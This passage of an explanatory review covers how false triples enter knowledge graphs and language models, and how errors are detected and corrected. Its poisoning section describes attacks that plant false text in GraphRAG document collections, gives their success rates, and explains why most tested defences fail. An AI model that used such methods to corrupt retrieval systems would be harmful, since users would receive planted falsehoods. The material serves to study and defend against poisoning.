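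The defence works only if the graph is accurate. If an attacker planted a false triple in it, the program would approve the matching false claim and might flag the true one. A specialist graph that only its curators can edit is much harder to corrupt than the open web, which is a good reason to keep the two separate. If a developer filled gaps in the graph by extracting triples from web pages, an attacker could corrupt it by putting false claims on those pages.

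### Poisoning a graph through its documents

Attackers can corrupt a model's answers faster through retrieval than through training. Two studies examined attacks on retrieval systems that first turn their documents into a graph. The attackers could add text to the document collection but could not edit the graph, see the other documents or change the software. They knew which questions' answers they wanted to corrupt.

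Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, first tried PoisonedRAG, an attack designed for ordinary retrieval. It was less successful against Microsoft's GraphRAG. They then designed a stronger attack, which targets relations that several questions depend on, so that one false relation can corrupt more than one answer. The table shows how often each attack led to a wrong answer:

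| Subject of the questions | PoisonedRAG, ordinary retrieval | PoisonedRAG, GraphRAG | New attack, GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |

The researchers suggest two reasons why graphs resisted the older attack. When true and false text appeared together, the extractor sometimes left out the false statement or described the relation correctly. The search program also favoured entities with many connections, and a newly planted entity had few. The new attack overcame this resistance and needed 16% to 32% less added text per question than PoisonedRAG. Answers to untargeted questions stayed the same.

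These rates count any wrong answer as a success, so they could include mistakes that GraphRAG would have made anyway. Such mistakes probably don't explain much of the result, because the new attack still succeeded between 73.8% and 95.0% of the time when the attackers had to produce one particular wrong answer.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KEPo*, reached similar conclusions with different questions and another new attack, KEPo. They counted a success only if the answer supported the attacker's chosen falsehood, and they tested two ways of searching the graph. Local search looks at entities and relations close to the question, while global search uses summaries of whole groups of entities. The figures are averages over three sets of questions:

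| Attack | Ordinary retrieval | GraphRAG, local search | GraphRAG, global search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 79.8% | 40.1% | 10.7% |
| The attack from *GraphRAG under Fire* | 79.5% | 53.8% | 10.7% |
| KEPo | 80.8% | 73.1% | 33.1% |

Global search was much harder to corrupt, presumably because a small amount of false text has little influence on a summary of many documents. On one set of questions, no attack on global search succeeded more than 11% of the time. In tests on LightRAG, another graph system, changing the model that wrote the answers made little difference to KEPo's success rate. With local search, that rate ranged from 57% to 76% across models from four developers and the three sets of questions.

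The 2025 attack had a slightly lower success rate in this study than in the original one on general-knowledge questions (80.2% against 89.2%) and a much lower one on medical questions (28.7% against 75.8%). The two studies used different medical questions, and researchers presenting a new attack have little incentive to tune a competing one. The success rate of a poisoning attack evidently depends heavily on the documents and questions, so neither study can provide a typical figure.

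A graph can make a false claim less likely to reach the model but more persuasive if it does. The finding that graphs resist PoisonedRAG is therefore compatible with an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o-mini resisted false documents better when they were presented as text than as a graph. That experiment tested whether the model would reject false evidence it had already received. The poisoning studies also include the earlier stages, where true documents compete with the false ones and the planted text may never reach the model.

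Both studies also placed the false text directly in the collection. A real attacker would first have to get it there, and a volunteer, a moderator or a filter might remove it. If one planted document in ten reached the collection, a success rate of 73% would fall to about 7% per attempt. An attacker targeting a company that builds its graph from internal documents would need access to those documents or to a supplier's.

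### Which defences reduced the damage

Most of the defences in the two studies did little. Liang and colleagues tested the following against their attack:

| Defence | Effect |
|---|---|
| Rewording the user's question | Success fell by 0 to 2.9 points |
| Letting the model use its own knowledge | Success fell by 0.9 to 5.8 points |
| Comparing the reasoning in three answers | Stopped about 10% of attacks in geography and medicine, and almost none in cybersecurity |
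| Flagging text with unusual word patterns | Little better than chance for false text by GPT-4o |
| Labelling each passage with a trust score | Success fell from 89.2% to 45.7% on general knowledge |

For false text written by Llama 3.1 8B, the word-pattern test was somewhat better, but catching 80% of it meant wrongly flagging 60% of the clean text.

Chen and colleagues tried three defences against KEPo, and each lowered its success by less than one point. Two were designed to stop hidden commands, such as an instruction to ignore the user. A planted falsehood contains no command, so the failure of these two is unsurprising and is little evidence of how defences that check facts would perform.

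Trust scores were the only defence that made a large difference, but the test made them look easier to use than they are. The researchers gave every poisoned passage a score of 3 out of 5 and every clean one a 5, so the scores already separated the two. A real system would have to assign scores without knowing which passages were poisoned, and an attacker's edit to a trusted source would receive that source's high score. Even with perfectly assigned scores, nearly half of the attacks succeeded.

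Still, the result is a good argument for keeping provenance with every triple. A system can't lower the weight of a suspicious source if the graph no longer records which source each triple came from. Provenance also lets people remove every triple from a source they later discover was poisoned.

### Propaganda written for models

The most discussed real campaign involves news text, not structured data. The Pravda network, a group of websites, republishes pro-Russian claims in many languages. It has few human readers, which led some researchers to suspect that its operators are writing for search engines and AI models.

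In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots, tested on 15 false claims the network had spread, repeated them about a third of the time. Some prompts asked about a claim neutrally, but others assumed it was true or asked for an article promoting it, so the figure does not measure how often an ordinary user would encounter these claims.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this interpretation. They tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to websites linked to the Kremlin. These references appeared mostly when reliable sources had published little on the subject. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available information, and found little evidence of successful manipulation.

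The two explanations are partly compatible, because an attacker can exploit a gap without having created it. They differ on how much influence the campaign has and how to reduce it. If volume is the problem, developers should block the network's sites. If gaps are the problem, blocking would help only until another unreliable site filled them, and publishing accurate information on neglected subjects would do more.

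Neither test can show whether the propaganda changed what any model learned in training. Several of the chatbots could search the web, so they may have found the false claims there. There also seems to be no published evidence of a similar campaign to plant false triples in Wikidata for models to learn. Such a campaign would be hard to recognise, since a few plausible edits to obscure entries would look like volunteers' ordinary mistakes.

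## Finding errors and getting corrections through

Someone has to notice an error before it can be corrected, and the correction then has to reach every place that holds a copy. Suppose a volunteer discovers that a knowledge graph wrongly gives a composer's birthplace as Linz and changes it to Graz. The old triple may survive in other graphs, in the indexes of retrieval systems and in the weights of models that learned it.

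### Checking types

The cheapest checks use the graph's own schema. *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* applies them to about 600,000 DBpedia triples. A program compares the classes that each predicate's definition expects with those recorded for the actual entities, and gives the triple one of four labels:

| Label | Reason | About 10,000 important entities | 1,000 random entities |
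|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | The classes match | 36% | 48% |
| Possibly valid | The predicate's definition is incomplete | 42% | 27% |
| Possibly valid | An entity has no recorded class | 7% | 7% |
| Invalid | A recorded class contradicts the definition | 15% | 18% |

The program could not fully check about half of the triples for important entities, mostly because the schema was incomplete.

The rules correctly reject triples such as (Ibn al-Tilmidh, occupation, Baghdad), since a city is not an occupation. But they also reject (LooCafe, founded by, Abhishek Nath), because the definition requires a founder to be an "agent" and DBpedia records Nath as a "person", which its hierarchy evidently does not place under "agent". Nath did found the company, so a filter that relied on the label would delete a true fact. Another definition allows only academic journals to have an academic discipline,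 so the rules also reject the triple linking Albert Einstein to physics.

The researchers rewrote the definitions of several dozen predicates and tested the new versions on 1,243 triples that two of them had labelled by hand. About 81% of these triples were good before any filtering. A filter that kept only "valid" triples retained 49% of the good ones with the original definitions and about three quarters with the new ones. With the new definitions, 98% of the triples it kept were good. A milder filter, which removed only contradictions, retained 92% of the good triples, but about 9% of the triples it kept were bad.

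The annotators accepted any triple that made sense, even if it was factually wrong, so the 98% does not measure accuracy. They would have accepted (composer, place of birth, Linz).

Type rules also produce more warnings than people can review. If they flagged 15% of a graph with 262 million triples, reviewers would have 39 million to check, which would take about 270,000 hours at 25 seconds each. Reviewers therefore need a way to rank the triples by how suspicious they are.

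### Detectors that learn from examples

Irrera, Marchesin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trust*, describe a detector called ALADDIN that gives every triple a score. It starts from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the entities and predicates in a graph. A training method called TransE adjusts these numbers so that, for triples in the graph:

subject + predicate ≈ object

The numbers for Mozart plus those for "place of birth" should come close to the numbers for Salzburg. ALADDIN joins the three lists, each with 384 numbers, and computes a weighted sum:

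score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁₅₂x₁₁₅₂ + b

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that DBpedia facts people have labelled true score near 1 and those they have labelled false score near 0.

Human feedback then refines the weights. An expert sees a card with an entity's most important facts, like a search engine's panel, and marks each fact as correct or incorrect. If a fact scores 0.5 or less, the card also shows a suggested replacement. ALADDIN learns only from facts whose scores were far from the expert's verdict, so that a long run of easy true facts does not distort the weights. In the experiment, one expert's feedback supplied 300 such facts.

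The feedback raised the F1 score from 0.79 to 0.83, but balanced accuracy only from 0.63 to 0.64. Balanced accuracy averages the share of true facts accepted and the share of false facts rejected, and guessing gives 0.5. It is more informative here because about 85% of the facts were true and the F1 score appears to be the one for true facts, so a program that accepted everything would have scored about 0.92 on F1.

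Irrera and colleagues also report that feedback raised precision among the most suspicious 20% of facts from 0.34 to 0.77. This is hard to reconcile with the reported recall of 0.61. Out of 1,000 test facts, a precision of 0.77 would mean that 154 of the 200 flagged were false. That is about as many as the whole test set should contain, so recall would be close to 1. The precision may be an average over true and false facts, in which case it does not show how many errors a reviewer would find.

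The same paper uses estimated truth to order search results. Its eRank formula adds an entity's relevance to the average estimated truth of its facts:

eRank = relevance + average truth

eRank would place an entity with a relevance of 0.75 and an average truth of 0.90 above one with a relevance of 0.80 and an average truth of 0.83. In tests on 12 search systems, it changed the order of results considerably but changed the standard measure of relevance by no more than 0.01. However, the truth estimates came from sorting facts by popularity into seven large groups, whose accuracy ranged from 83% to 90%. Every fact in a group received the same estimate, so eRank can't distinguish an entity's false birthplace from its correct profession.

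### Why planted errors are easier to find

Researchers rarely have a list of a graph's real errors, so they often test detectors by adding false triples. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (Zhang, 2025) does this with part of NELL. Its detector, CAGED, builds two networks of triples, one linking them through their subjects and the other through their objects. A triple looks suspicious if it fits its neighbours differently in the two networks, or if the vectors for its subject and predicate do not add up to the vector for its object.

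The table shows what share of the flagged triples were planted errors when each method flagged as many triples as Zhang had planted:

| Planted errors in the graph | CAGED | TransE alone | Random flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52% | 38% | 5% |
| 15% | 60% | 54% | 15% |

CAGED's flags were right slightly more often because errors were three times as common, though it was no better at detecting them.

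A common way to plant an error is to replace one entity at random, which can produce absurd triples such as (Newton, nationality, Google). Zhang contrasts this with (Bruce Lee, place of birth, China). Lee was born in San Francisco but grew up in Hong Kong, so the false triple fits other facts about him well. Real mistakes often involve such related entities. *An assertion and alignment correction framework for large scale knowledge bases* gives the example of a fact about Manchester United that is attached to Manchester City.

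The test may also understate CAGED's ability, because NELL already contained errors of its own, and the test counted any of these that CAGED flagged as false alarms.

*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) uses more realistic errors, such as wrong units and swapped labels, in an artificial collection of materials-science measurements. With errors in 15% of the records, reviewers who checked the most suspicious 15% would find 83% of the errors. These results are better than CAGED's, but many materials had several reported measurements to compare, whereas a detector would have little to compare for an obscure composer. *NGDBench* (2026) reports that the amount and type of noise vary greatly between real datasets, so a test at one or two fixed error rates is a poor guide to performance on other datasets.

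### From a warning to a repair

Maintainers often delete a triple once they know it is wrong, but this leaves the correct fact missing. The correction framework from the Manchester example is designed to find the correct value instead. It collects entities whose names resemble the wrong value, estimates how well each one fits the subject, and rejects those that break patterns in the rest of the graph.

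The program found the right replacement for about 70% of the test cases from DBpedia and 61% of those from a medical graph. The researchers had already identified the faulty triples in both tests. The DBpedia triples had plain text where there should have been a link to an entity, as in (Yangtze River, passes area, "three gorges district"), so they were not necessarily false. People would still have to repair the remaining cases and check the program's suggestions.

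Even after someone corrects a false triple, the next DBpedia extraction will restore it if the Wikipedia infobox still lists Linz. If the infobox lists Graz and the extractor misread it, editing Wikipedia will not help, and someone has to fix the extractor. Maintainers therefore need to know whether an error came from the extraction or the source before they can correct it permanently.

### Old evidence in retrieval systems

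When a retrieval system rebuilds its index after a correction, it has to remove the old triple as well as add the new one. A system that only adds new records from each release would contain both Linz and Graz. In graph-based retrieval, a summary that a language model wrote from the old triple will still include Linz until the system regenerates it. The original documents may include Linz too.

Outdated documents are a serious problem because models tend to follow them even when they would otherwise answer correctly. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which the correct answer had changed, such as a withdrawn medical recommendation or an overruled legal doctrine. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly without documents. A single outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers.

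That high figure apparently comes from prompts that included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge. In a comparison on two smaller models, such an instruction raised the share of overturned answers from 30% to 66% for Llama and from 37% to 75% for Qwen. Developers who use such instructions to make models accept corrections will therefore also make them accept outdated claims.

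In the same study, four open models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials when given them. The main difficulty is getting the system to fetch the new document and leave out the old one. Ranking documents partly by date reduced the harm by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top.

Giving the models the dates was not enough either. When Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document with two different current dates, one before the advice changed and one after, the answers changed little. When the prompt also stated when the advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50 of them, depending on the format. This supports keeping end dates attached to triples, such as the end of a footballer's time at a club. An end date would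 be wrong for the Linz birthplace, though, because the composer was never born there.

### Old answers in trained models

A trained model keeps the old answer after the graph changes. The next model may learn the correction, but only if the developer collects the training text after the correction is made and the old copies do not outnumber the new ones. *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that major updates to models are rare. It also finds that several models have more than one partial knowledge cutoff, so neither the release date nor the official cutoff shows whether a model was trained on a particular correction.

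Outdated answers can be as confident as correct ones. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 3,511 questions whose answers have dated histories in Wikidata. When asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach, instead of Luis Enrique. Methods based on uncertainty, consistency or signs of correctness did about as well as guessing at detecting facts that had changed since a model's cutoff (AUROC 0.49 to 0.56).

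A probe trained on the models' internal activity did much better, at 0.80 to 0.93. The models could not have learned about changes after their training ended, so the probe presumably detects signs that a fact was likely to change. Such a probe can help a system decide when to search: if the system could check only 20% of its answers, the probe would find 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 45% for a measure of uncertainty. It would probably not help with the composer, because a birthplace does not change and nothing about the question suggests that the answer needs updating.

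### Editing a fact inside a model

Model editing is meant to correct a fact without retraining the whole model. ROME, one of the best-known methods, changes a single layer. The layer multiplies its input *x* by a grid of weights *W*, and ROME adds a correction made from two lists of numbers, *u* and *v*:

new output = Wx + u(v · x)

ROME chooses *v* to respond strongly to the subject, such as the composer's name, and *u* to move the output toward the new answer. The edit also changes the output for any other input that overlaps with *v*, so it can affect unrelated facts.

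In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that editing works much less well than earlier tests suggested. They used six methods to correct a Llama 2 model's wrong answers to questions. On average, the edited model gave the right answer 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. Those tests fed the model the correct words as it wrote its answer and cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, so a model could pass even if it would have gone on to contradict itself. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row, the success rate fell to about 10%.

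A successful edit should also change answers that depend on the edited fact. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses the musician Prince, who founded Paisley Park Records, as an example. If an edit gives Prince a different sibling, the model should also change its answers about the profession of Prince's sibling and the sibling of the label's founder. Its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same.

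Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, compared methods on questions of this type, using 100 edits:

| Method | GPT-J-6B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| New fact supplied in the prompt | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| WISE, which adds a side memory to the model | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| INLAY, which stores edits in a separate table | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| AlphaEdit, which changes weights | 0.14 | 0.17 |
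| ROME, which changes weights | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| No edit | 0.07 | 0.15 |

On Qwen, ROME did no better than leaving the model unedited. Supplying the fact in the prompt worked best on both models, though most of the related answers were still wrong. This result is more convincing because Singh developed INLAY and had no incentive to favour retrieval. INLAY does have practical advantages. Adding an edit takes 5 to 15 milliseconds, and deleting its row removes the edit completely.

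Slocum and colleagues saw the same weakness in a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, where AlphaEdit often changed one aspect of a fact without changing the model's answers about its consequences. Training the model on invented documents had a much deeper effect but took thousands of documents for each fact. A true correction might need fewer because it agrees with the rest of what the model has learned.

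Even so, preparing documents for every correction would be impractical. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) made 506,035 questions from five months of Wikidata changes, about 100,000 a month. Many of these were new facts rather than corrections. At this scale, retrieval and continued training could both outperform specialised editing methods.

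### Choosing a measure and keeping the record

No single measure covers the whole route from a false triple to a model's answer:

| Measure | Cost and speed | What it handles best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type rules | Cheap enough for a whole graph | Values of the wrong kind | Miss plausible errors and reject some true facts |
| Learned detectors | Cheap after people have labelled examples | Triples that fit poorly with related ones | Real errors often fit well |
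| Comparison with the cited source | Slow if people do it | Extraction errors | Approves source errors |
| Rebuilding a retrieval index | Fast compared with retraining | Errors that someone has already corrected | Old documents and summaries may remain |
| Editing weights | Seconds for each fact | Direct questions about one fact | Related answers and large numbers of edits |
| Retraining | Very expensive and infrequent | Corrections that appear widely in the new text | Old copies may still outnumber them |

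Updating the retrieval system is usually the best first step for an urgent correction to an obscure fact. It is much faster than retraining and, on current evidence, more reliable than editing the model's weights. But a model that answers without searching will still give the uncorrected answer, Linz.

A correction is also more useful to the model if it includes its history. A bare triple, (composer, place of birth, Graz), only contradicts an old web page that gives Linz. A fuller record could add that Graz comes from a baptismal register, and that the graph previously listed Linz because an extractor misread the page. The model would then have evidence for Graz over Linz. Explicit validity limits have worked, which suggests that large models could use such a note, but nobody seems to have tested this with claims that were never true.

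A record's confidence scores should separate the probability that the extractor read the page correctly from the probability that the fact is true. The model can use these scores only if the program that turns triples into sentences includes them.

Version records also have a drawback. If editors delete the Linz triple, other systems may never receive notice that it was wrong. If editors instead keep it and mark it as deprecated, a program that copies the value without the mark will spread the error again.
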